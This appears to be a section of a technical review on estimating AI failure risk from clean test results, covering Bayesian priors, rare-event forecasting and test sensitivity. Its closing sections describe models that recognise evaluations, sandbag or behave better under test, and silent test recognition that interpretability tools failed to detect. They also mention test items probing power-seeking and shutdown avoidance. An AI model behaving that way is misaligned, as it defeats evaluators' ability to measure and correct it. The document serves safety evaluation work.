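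Another complaint is that the lower probability is still zero after a million clean trials, as it is after ten. Coolen and Utkin defend this in the example of new kinds of failure, on the grounds that zero means the data contain no strong evidence that the event can happen at all. This is a fair description of a clean result, but if the evaluator has seen a very similar model fail, it describes her knowledge poorly, and she has grounds to drop the priors whose *a* is close to 0.

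Bernard uses a result of 0 in 100 to refute the common belief that reasonable priors agree once the sample is large. With s = 1, the probability that p is above 0.1% ranges from 0 to 90.5%, depending on the prior. The width of that interval is 0.999¹⁰⁰, which is also the chance that a model with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% would have no failures in 100 trials. A wide interval can still be informative, because it shows that a model at the threshold would probably have passed anyway. The interval narrows to 37 percentage points after 1,000 trials without a failure and to 0.005 percentage points after 10,000.

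Allowing every prior is not a useful way to avoid choosing s, because evidence can't change some priors. One such prior assigns 100% probability to p being 0.2%, and still does after any number of clean trials, so the upper probability that p exceeds 0.1% is always 100%. Bernard sums up this limit, in which s goes to infinity, as "You never learn anything!" To learn from a test, an analyst has to exclude some priors, and she can't use the test to decide which.

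The imprecise Dirichlet model can have the same problem even when s is small. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, proved that if the scorer has any chance of recording a failure as a non-failure, the upper probability of a failure on the next trial stays at 100% however many clean trials there are. This is because the set contains priors that put almost all their probability on the tested model failing every time. An assessor with such a prior would sooner believe that the scorer had missed 1,000 failures in a row than change her mind. Since no real scorer is perfect, Piatti and colleagues ask how anyone can justify using the imprecise Dirichlet model in practice.

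The priors responsible are very extreme. In an example with 35 observations and a 20% error rate, Piatti and colleagues plot the predicted probability against a/s, the share of imagined failures in the prior. The probability stays near 34% over almost the whole range and climbs to 100% only when that share is within 0.00001 of 1. Excluding such priors lets the evaluator learn from the trials again. For example, with s = 1, a at most 0.999 and a scorer that misses 1% of failures, the upper probability after 1,000 clean trials is about 0.10%. Piatti and colleagues object that this gives up the claim to start from complete ignorance, because the interval before the test no longer reaches 100%. In this example it would still reach 99.9%, which seems a small concession for an evaluator who wants to use her results.

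### Deciding from an interval

The company in the earlier examples releases a model only if there is less than a 5% chance that p exceeds 0.1%. After 1,000 clean trials with s = 1, that chance is between 0 and 37%, so the company would release the model under some priors in the set but not others. Coolen and Utkin advise basing such decisions on the pessimistic end, which for an accident is the upper probability. The company would then hold the model back until it had 2,995 clean trials, or about 4,740 if it had chosen s = 2. Because the lower probability is always zero, at least some priors in the set allow release after any clean result, so the decision either is release under every prior or depends on the prior.

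*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* distinguishes two uses of such an interval. An analyst can check whether the prior matters by looking at the gap between the limits, or can be cautious and accept the software only if the worse limit is good enough. Decision theorists call the cautious rule maximin because it chooses the action whose worst expected outcome is best.

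Which end of the range is worse depends on the decision. When the newborn tested positive for a rare disorder, the test's false-positive rate was uncertain, even after about 13,000 correct negatives. With s = 1, that rate lies between 0 and 1 in 13,001, so the baby's chance of having the disorder is between 4.9% and 100%. The low end of the false-positive rate is worse here because it makes the disorder more likely, and her parents would want to plan for it.

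### Stating only part of a prior

The imprecise Dirichlet model suits someone who knows almost nothing before the test. Developers usually know something, though rarely enough to justify a full prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what she can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that p is at most 0.0001". She then reports the least favourable result among all priors consistent with this statement.

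Suppose she wants to claim that p is at most 0.001. Her lowest possible confidence in the claim after 1,000 clean trials is the smallest posterior probability it can have under any prior consistent with the 90% statement.

The opponent has to place 90% of the probability somewhere between 0 and 0.0001, where it supports the claim. He wants the clean result to strengthen it as little as possible, so he puts all of it at 0.0001, the rate in that range at which a clean result is least likely. The other 10% can go anywhere above 0.0001. It does the most damage where it contradicts the claim but the test has trouble ruling it out, which is just above 0.001. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the claim is then

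(0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) / (0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) = 0.8144 / (0.8144 + 0.0368) = 95.7%

No prior that fits her statement gives a lower figure. The calculation is the comparison of two failure rates from the last section, with the opponent choosing the rates. A clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by about 2.5, wherever they start:

| Confidence before the test that p is at most 0.0001 | Lowest confidence after 1,000 clean trials that p is at most 0.001 | Clean trials needed for 95% |
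|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 71% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 95.7% | 830 |

A frequentist needs 2,995 trials without a failure for the same threshold at 95% confidence, although that confidence has a different meaning. The conservative method requires fewer only if the assessor starts out at least 56% sure of the stricter rate. The method is "conservative" in that it uses the least favourable prior consistent with the beliefs she has stated. It doesn't protect her if the 90% was too high.

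*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proves the general result, which also allows for some failures during the test. The paper applies it to how far self-driving cars must travel without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. The frequentist answer is 275 million miles. The conservative answer is 69 million miles for an assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million for one who is only 10% sure.

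With this method, no amount of testing in the running example can support a claim that p is below 0.00005. The assessor has not said how her 90% is spread between 0 and 0.0001, so the opponent can put all of it at 0.0001, which leaves her lowest confidence in that claim at zero.

### Conservative claims in practice

The method grew out of a dispute over the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. In the early 1990s, the plan required the software in the reactor's main protection system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this, and the regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000, partly because a simpler backup system could provide more of the protection. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall the informal reasoning at the time,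 which was that if we are fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, we can surely treat 1 in 1,000 as true. They wanted to find out when that reasoning is justified.

Before any testing, an expert might be 99% sure that the failure rate is at most y. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is the probability that the software always fails, which alone gives a 1% chance of failure on the next demand. To claim that this chance is at most 1 in 1,000, the expert would have to be 99.91% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.

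Tests without failures quickly lower the worst-case probability of a failure on the next demand, because they rule out high failure rates. The table shows Bishop and colleagues' figures for this probability when an expert's stated belief concerns a failure rate of 0.05%.

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 0.05% | No tests | 50 clean tests | 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
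| 90% | 10.0% | 0.128% | 0.054% |
| 95% | 5.0% | 0.088% | 0.052% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 0.057% | 0.050% |

Most of the drop comes in the first 50 tests, and further tests can never bring the figure below 0.05%. Bishop and colleagues thought that real experts would find this too pessimistic after long service without a failure. One remedy is to add a point mass at zero, as in the last section. If the point mass holds half of the probability, the 90% row falls to 0.019% after 1,000 clean tests.

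The 2025 paper *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* shows how much more an ordinary prior may assume than its user meant. An assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 failure-free demands before she can be 99% sure that the next 46 will also be failure-free. The paper keeps the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, but no longer assumes that probability is spread evenly within each range. The assessor then needs 46,861 failure-free demands.

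The increase comes almost entirely from the top range, which holds 99.99% of the probability. The uniform prior spreads that probability up to a failure rate of 100%, so a few failure-free demands eliminate most of it. The worst-case prior concentrates it at a failure rate of about 1 in 4,200, so it takes thousands of failure-free demands to reduce it much. If the assessor divides the scale into narrower ranges, the answer moves back toward that of the uniform prior.

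The number of clean demands the conservative method needs also depends on the claim. To support a 90% chance of surviving the next 500 demands, the uniform prior still needs 4,602 clean demands, but the conservative method needs 49,322. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor for self-driving cars that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They found that if the log gives the number of failures but not their type, even an attempt to use it cautiously can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. All of the figures above assume independent trials, but *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* shows how to relax that assumption.

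### A set of priors for language models

Researchers have begun to use sets of priors to assess language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced HIP-LLM, a method that groups related tasks so that results on one inform the estimate for another. The paper's open problems include how to define a failure and how to elicit imprecise priors from experts.

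*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, November 2026) extended the method to systems in which several models work together. It tested for ordinary errors, not dangerous capabilities, but one model produced a zero-failure result. Three models read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for nine substances, ten times each. An answer counted as a failure unless it matched the agency's list exactly. The table gives the results for the seven substances with more than one hazard statement.

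| Model | Failures | Range of estimated failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.03% to 2.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 10.2% to 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 42.3% to 43.7% |

The choice of prior hardly matters for the model that failed 30 times, but for the one that never failed, the highest estimate is almost 90 times the lowest. The lowest estimate would be zero in the imprecise Dirichlet model, but here it is above zero because this set leaves out the most extreme priors. Tunctürk and colleagues warn that the range covers only differences between priors, not sampling uncertainty. Its upper end can therefore be lower than the frequentist 95% bound, which is 4.2% for 70 trials with no failures.

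None of the models failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. After 20 clean runs each, the upper estimates of the failure probability were 7.6% for GPT-5-mini and 13.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. HIP-LLM's estimates also drew on results from the other seven substances, so the same clean result gave a higher upper estimate for a model that had done badly on those. That seems right if the two kinds of task are related, but the prior then includes an assumption about how they are related.

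Tunctürk and colleagues also asked whether a majority vote among the three models would be more reliable than the best model alone. They weighted the two groups of substances by assumed use and estimated the vote's failure rate in two ways. The estimate was 3.6% to 6.2% when calculated from the models' separate results, and 1.2% to 5.0% when calculated from the votes themselves. The failure rate for GPT-5-mini, the best model, was estimated at 0.05% to 3.6%. Voting protected the system from the weakest model but was not clearly more reliable than GPT-5-mini alone. If the step that combines the answers also failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage even over the second-best model.

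These ranges treat ten runs on one substance as ten independent trials. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, GPT-5-mini still had no failures, but the upper estimate of its failure rate rose from 3.6% to 33.5%. The ranges for the vote and the best single model then overlapped, and there was no longer enough evidence to tell the two apart.

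## Predicting deployment from a clean test

If a single failure could be catastrophic, a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the probability of at least one failure in the next m uses. Both this probability and the estimated failure rate depend on the prior, but the probability depends on it more, even when every use resembles a test trial.

### From a posterior to a prediction

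An analyst who knew the failure rate p would put the chance of no failure in m uses at (1 − p)ᵐ. After a test she has only a posterior, so she has to average (1 − p)ᵐ over it. With a Beta(a, b) prior and n clean trials, the average is a product with one factor for each future use:

(b + n)/(a + b + n) × (b + n + 1)/(a + b + n + 1) × … × (b + n + m − 1)/(a + b + n + m − 1)

Each factor is the chance that one use is clean if all the earlier ones were. The factors creep towards 1 because every clean use would make the analyst a little more confident about the next. Statisticians call this a beta-binomial prediction. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), which deals with AI evaluation on small budgets, gives the same product and shows that for large m it shrinks in proportion to 1/mᵃ. If b is small compared with n, the product is close to

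(n / (n + m))ᵃ

Suppose a model has 0 failures in 1,000 trials and people then use it a million times, so the fraction n/(n + m) is 1/1,001. Under the uniform prior, a is 1, so the chance of no failure is about 0.1%. Under the Jeffreys prior, it is the square root of that fraction, about 3%. Under Winkler and colleagues' informative prior, with a = 0.042, it is 75%. The table gives the chance of no failure for shorter and longer deployments.

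| Prior | Next 1,000 uses | Next million uses | Next billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1, 1) | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Jeffreys (0.5, 0.5) | 71% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Neutral (1/3, 1/3) | 79% | 10% | 1% |
| Informative (0.224, 149) | 87% | 22% | 4.7% |
| Informative (0.042, 27.96) | 97% | 75% | 56% |

Over the next 1,000 uses, the highest predicted chance of no failure is about twice the lowest. Over a billion uses, it is more than 500,000 times the lowest. Doubling a only doubles the estimated failure rate, but it squares the chance of no failure, because a is an exponent in that calculation. Each tenfold increase in the total number of trials and uses multiplies the chance of no failure by 0.1 if a is 1, by 0.32 if a is 0.5, and by 0.91 if a is 0.042.

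The two informative priors fit the same pair of judgements about a medical risk, yet they give 75% and 22% for a million uses. A model is likely to get through a million uses without a failure only if its failure rate is around 1 in a million or lower. 1,000 trials provide almost no information about how probable such rates are, so the posterior in that range is nearly the same as the prior.

Other kinds of prior widen the range of predictions further. Beta priors with s = 1 give probabilities from 0.1% to 100% for no failures in the million uses. The uniform prior gives 0.1%, but an analyst who puts half her prior probability on a failure rate of exactly zero and spreads the rest uniformly gets 99.9%.

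The number of clean trials a company needs also depends heavily on the prior. To be 95% sure of no failure in a million uses, it needs 19 million clean trials under the uniform prior, 9.3 million under the Jeffreys prior, and about 420,000 under the prior with a = 0.042.

### Using a single rate instead

It is tempting to skip the averaging, choose one value for p and calculate (1 − p)ᵐ. After 0 failures in 1,000 trials, this gives very different answers depending on the value chosen:

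| Method | Chance of no failure in 1,000 uses | Chance of no failure in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate, 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Mean rate under the uniform prior, 0.0998% | 37% | 10⁻⁴³⁴ |
| 95% upper bound, 0.299% | 5% | 10⁻¹³⁰¹ |
| Average over the uniform prior's posterior | 50% | 0.1% |

Using the mean understates the chance of a clean deployment because it ignores the possibility that p is far below the mean. Under the uniform prior, almost all of the 0.1% comes from that possibility. The general result is Jensen's inequality. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) applies it to repeated attempts at a task, where using the mean success probability can overstate the chance of at least one success.

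The mean rate is still the right input for the expected number of failures, which is m times that rate. For a million uses, that is about 1,000 failures under the uniform prior and 41 under the prior with a = 0.042. The second prior also gives a 75% chance of no failures, but if any occur, there will be about 160 on average. A company needs the expected number to plan how many incidents its staff must handle, but it needs the chance of no failures if it cannot tolerate even one.

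An upper bound on the failure rate only limits how likely a failure is in deployment. A tester who uses it can state with 95% confidence that the chance of a million uses without a failure is at least 10⁻¹³⁰¹, which is true but too low to be useful. To be 95% confident that the chance of any failure in those uses is at most 5%, she would need about 58 million clean trials.

### Littlewood and Strigini's failure-free result

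Software engineers met this problem when computers began to control aircraft, whose critical systems had to suffer less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what engineers could conclude about such a system from a period of perfect operation. They measured time in hours instead of counting trials, and assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

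((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

As before, a and b are the prior's pseudo-counts, but b is now measured in hours. This is the continuous-time version of the approximation for a beta prior.

Littlewood and Strigini used a prior that is flat over all failure rates to represent an observer who starts with no particular knowledge. Under this prior, a program that has run for time t₀ without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving a further time t. It therefore has a 50:50 chance of surviving another period of the same length. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, engineers would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

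An observer with stronger prior beliefs needs less testing, but Littlewood and Strigini showed how strong those beliefs have to be. Suppose a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and engineers can test it for only 1,000. A prior with a = 0.11 and b = 837 meets this requirement after a clean test, but an observer with that prior gave the program a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began. Another prior that meets the requirement, with a = 0.5, starts at 49.9%. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who believes in a million-hour system after such a short test must have believed in it beforehand.

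The two examples slightly overstate the case. A prior with a of about 0.1003 and b of 1 hour starts at 25% and still reaches 50%. But an observer with this prior gave the program only an even chance of passing the test, so she learned more when it passed.

For any prior, the chance of a clean deployment after a clean test equals the prior chance that both are clean divided by the prior chance that the test is clean. If an analyst gave the model a 50% chance of passing the test, a pass can therefore at most double her confidence in a clean deployment. Under the prior with a = 0.042, the model had an 86% chance of passing 1,000 trials and a 64% chance of getting through both those trials and the next million uses without a failure. Dividing 64% by 86% gives the 75% in the table. Most of that 75% came from the prior, since the chance of a clean deployment was already at least 64% before testing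 began.

Littlewood and Strigini were willing to accept strong priors that had a scientific foundation. They considered several possible sources for that foundation, including experience with similar earlier systems, but thought that even combining them would fall well short of the aircraft requirement.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that the basic message of their earlier paper still held, although some details had changed. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so other doubts mattered more, such as whether engineers could trust the software that ran the tests and judged the results. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that if they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claimed failure rate, alongside the rate itself.

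Littlewood and Strigini were often cited as saying that nobody could justify a claim better than 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They denied having set any such limit, and called it absurd to apply one limit to all systems. What an assessor can claim depends on the system, the evidence and how much confidence she needs. In AI evaluation, their argument rules out claiming very high reliability from a short clean test alone, but it leaves open what better evidence could support.

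### Measuring near misses

Evaluators can get better evidence by making the trials more like real use, as Williams and colleagues did in OpenAI's deployment simulation. Across 60 comparisons, their predicted rates correlated strongly with the actual rates after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, and the actual figure was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments.

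Realistic trials still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%).

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more out of each query than a pass or a failure. A model that refuses a dangerous request today might answer the same request once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Two queries can both produce harmless responses in a test even though one is far more likely than the other to produce a harmful one later. Their method uses these differences to forecast the riskiest queries in deployment:

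1. Draw a sample of test queries from the same source as the deployment queries.
2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each one.
3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the share 1/m, where m is the number of deployment queries, and convert the score there back into a probability.

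For example, suppose that the riskiest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, the tenth riskiest has 10⁻⁶, and the fitted line passes through both. The tenth riskiest of 1,000 represents the riskiest in 100, so going from 100 queries to 1,000 reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Because the line is straight on this scale, each further tenfold increase in queries reduces the exponent by a third of its current value, to 2.67, 1.78 and then 1.19. The riskiest of a million queries would therefore have an elicitation probability of about 6.5%, even though a test with one response to each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have been clean.

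The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three distributions, and one of these, the Gumbel, gives a straight line on this plot. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with how a language model's prediction error falls during training.

The method forecasts the highest elicitation probability in deployment and the number of queries whose probability will exceed a given level. Jones and colleagues combined the forecast tail with the measured probabilities to estimate the chance of at least one failure when the model responds once to each deployment query. Deciding whether to release a model requires an estimate of this chance.

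### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They tested two Claude models before and after safety training. From 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten scores.

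| Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 orders of magnitude (about 50 times) | 2.4 (about 250 times) |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 (about 20 times) | 2.5 (about 300 times) |

The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describes the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates in a release decision, and the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

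In these experiments, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. Jones and colleagues could calculate it from the model's word probabilities without generating any responses. This method can measure very small probabilities, but it misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment, they instead sampled 100 to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. Their predictions were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

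They also tried the method on ordinary use, with 100,000 system prompts that gave a model different jobs and personalities. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to seek power or avoid being shut down. When no tested prompt had raised the probability of choosing such an option above 50%, the forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points.

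### What the forecast replaces and what it adds

With a beta prior, the analyst has to assume how probable very low failure rates are, and a clean test hardly corrects that assumption. Jones and colleagues measure how risk varies between queries, so they need no value of a. They instead assume that the ten highest scores lie on a line that continues far beyond the test, and that test and deployment queries come from the same source. Real attackers may violate the second assumption by changing their queries in response to the model's answers. The longest forecasts that Jones and colleagues could check covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, and they left calculating a margin of error for each forecast to later work.

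The method also cannot be used by a developer who has only 0 failures in 1,000 trials, unless they do further testing or have access to the model's word probabilities. If the testers measure elicitation probabilities by sampling, a query that never produces the behaviour gets a probability of zero, which has no finite score. The testers need at least ten queries that have each produced the behaviour at least once. When 100 responses per query did not give Jones and colleagues ten such queries, they sampled 500 per query.

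The same difficulty affects a method that keeps the beta distribution but estimates a from data. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) fits a and b to a model's successes on many problems, then predicts how many the model will solve given far more attempts. It uses most of its samples on the hardest problems, because those determine the result at large numbers of attempts. On mathematics, programming and harmful requests, its predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods. But if the model fails every sampled attempt, the best fit is a success rate of zero, and the method predicts that the model will never succeed.

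It would help to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from the altered model, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. About 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000, but testers need access to the model's internals. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another way to estimate the probabilities of individual rare events and suggests using the results in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

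The measurements also show that a single response reveals little about a model's risk. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. Rewording a request could also greatly change the probability of a harmful response, even without any attempt at a jailbreak. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, that probability rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

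Angell and colleagues then used some of these queries to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. This was easier than predicting risk in a real release, because the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the measured one and a random split put rewordings of the same requests in both.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that Jones and colleagues' forecast can fail on natural data. They took real user prompts labelled toxic in a public dataset and measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

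They trace the errors to several causes. Random variation in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high. If the true tail bends upward instead of following a line, the forecast is too low. It can also be far too low when deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of query that the test set lacks, because the near misses then all come from ordinary queries. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's scores on common queries carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common ones can succeed.

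One proposal is to train the model to make its failures easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. The training needs safeguards, because in a version without them the forecast became more accurate but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

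## When the test could have missed the failure

The predictions so far assume that a trial could have produced a failure if the model were capable of one. But testers might have prompted the model badly or left out a tool it needed, or the model might have recognised the test and held back. Every trial would then share the same weakness, and running more trials would not remove it. An analyst who suspected such a weakness before the test can therefore still suspect it after any number of clean results.

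### A weakness that every trial shares

Test sensitivity is the probability that a procedure would produce a failure if the model had the capability. Suppose an analyst gives a 20% prior probability to the model being capable. If it is, a campaign with sensitivity s comes back clean with probability 1 − s. If it is not, the campaign is certain to come back clean. By Bayes' rule,

probability that the model is capable after a clean campaign = 0.2 × (1 − s) / (0.2 × (1 − s) + 0.8)

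With a prior of 20%, zero failures on a test with sensitivity s = 0.9 leaves a probability of 0.02/0.82, or 2.4%. If s is 0.5, the result is 0.1/0.9, or 11%. The number of prompts does not appear in the formula, so more prompts can help only by raising s, and any weakness the prompts share limits how high s can go.

To see the limit, let w be the probability that the campaign has a flaw that hides the capability completely. Suppose that without the flaw, a capable model would succeed in 1% of trials. The chance that a capable model gets through n trials without a failure is then

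w + (1 − w) × 0.99ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but w stays the same. The table gives the probability that the model is capable, assuming a prior of 20%.

| Clean trials | No chance of a shared flaw | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.4% | 9.7% | 14.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 2.4% | 11.1% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 2.4% | 11.1% |

An analyst who rules out a flaw shared by all the trials ends up almost certain that the model is incapable. Her colleague, who allows a 10% chance of such a flaw, is left with a 2.4% probability that the model is capable, and another 9,000 clean trials don't change his estimate. The clean result can't settle which of them is right about the test. It slightly raises the probability of a flaw, from 50% to 56% for someone who starts at 50%, because a flawed campaign comes back clean even when the model is capable.

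A second campaign helps if its weaknesses differ from the first's. If two campaigns, each with a sensitivity of 0.5, find no failures, the chance that the model is capable is 5.9% when their weaknesses are unrelated and 11% when they are the same. Testers who can run 1,000 trials may therefore learn more by splitting them between two methods with different weaknesses.

### Positive controls

Testers can estimate a test's sensitivity by running it on a positive control, a model they know has the capability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models. To check whether refusals explain the failures, testers can also run the test on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which developers often keep. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such a version as having no safeguards. If that version also never succeeds, refusal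 is not the explanation.

A few control runs give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If 10 out of 10 runs find the capability, the 95% lower bound on sensitivity is 74%. This uses the formula behind the rule of three, with successes and failures swapped. At that sensitivity, a clean campaign lowers the 20% prior to 6.1% instead of 2.4%. Testers need 29 successes in 29 runs to raise the lower bound to 90%, and each run has to be a whole campaign.

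Even a precise sensitivity figure measured on the control may not apply to the tested model. A model trained specifically to have a capability may display it more readily than one that picked it up in general training. Kaur mainly worries that the tested model may recognise the evaluation and behave differently, in which case the figure from the control is too high for the tested model.

The formula above needs only the test's sensitivity because an incapable model never really succeeds at the task. In a search for harmful responses, acceptable models sometimes fail too, so testers also need to know how often the procedure finds a failure in those models. Kaur's example is a campaign that finds a failure in 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. Five such campaigns that find no failures multiply the odds of danger by 0.13. A single clean campaign lowers the odds slightly more,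 multiplying them by 0.11, if it finds failures in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones.

### Tests that draw out too little

Under-elicitation means that a test doesn't bring out everything a model can do. One cause is a limit on how long the model may work, usually a cap on tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular raised those caps. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private hacking tasks. The models solved about 8% of these tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. If a test of such a task is capped at 10 million tokens, it may record no failures however often testers repeat it.

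A thousand attempts at 10 million tokens use as many tokens as 200 attempts at 50 million. If no attempt succeeds in either test, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.3% for the shorter attempts and 1.5% for the longer ones. The 0.3% bound applies only to a model that has to stop at 10 million tokens. An attacker could let the model run longer, and AISI's longer runs averaged only about $10 per attempt. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely and that the result may not hold outside cybersecurity.

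McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, checked other fields. They gave six models larger budgets on five benchmarks, running each task five times with feedback on whether each answer was correct and five times without it. The table shows the average gain compared with the budget that published evaluations typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain (points) |
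|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software gains are small partly because testers already use large token budgets on software benchmarks. UK AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues also included earlier data on 71 hacking tasks, where all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token cap.

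On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when it did not. Someone attacking a computer network can usually see whether an exploit worked, so a test without feedback may understate what that person could achieve with the model.

Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while later ones mostly kept improving. Positive controls are often older models, so testers who set the budget at the point where the control stops improving could cut the new model off too soon. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that unless testers describe how they elicited a model's capabilities, a claim about those capabilities is really a claim about a test configuration.

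### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a capability test could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In a test of behaviour, it could act better than it would in real use.

Developers usually measure how often a model recognizes a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI figures showing that this can be misleading. When AISI asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

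Donnelly and colleagues then tried to detect silent recognition from a model's internal activity. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. They used the sign to label each response and tested whether three families of interpretability methods could recover the labels. None did so reliably, although the researchers consider this case easier than a real one.

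When a system prompt told the model that it belonged to the family with this habit, the sign appeared in 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, 15% of its answers to conversations from real users, and 5% of its answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Obvious exam questions may therefore reveal a test far more often than harmful requests do, at least for this model.

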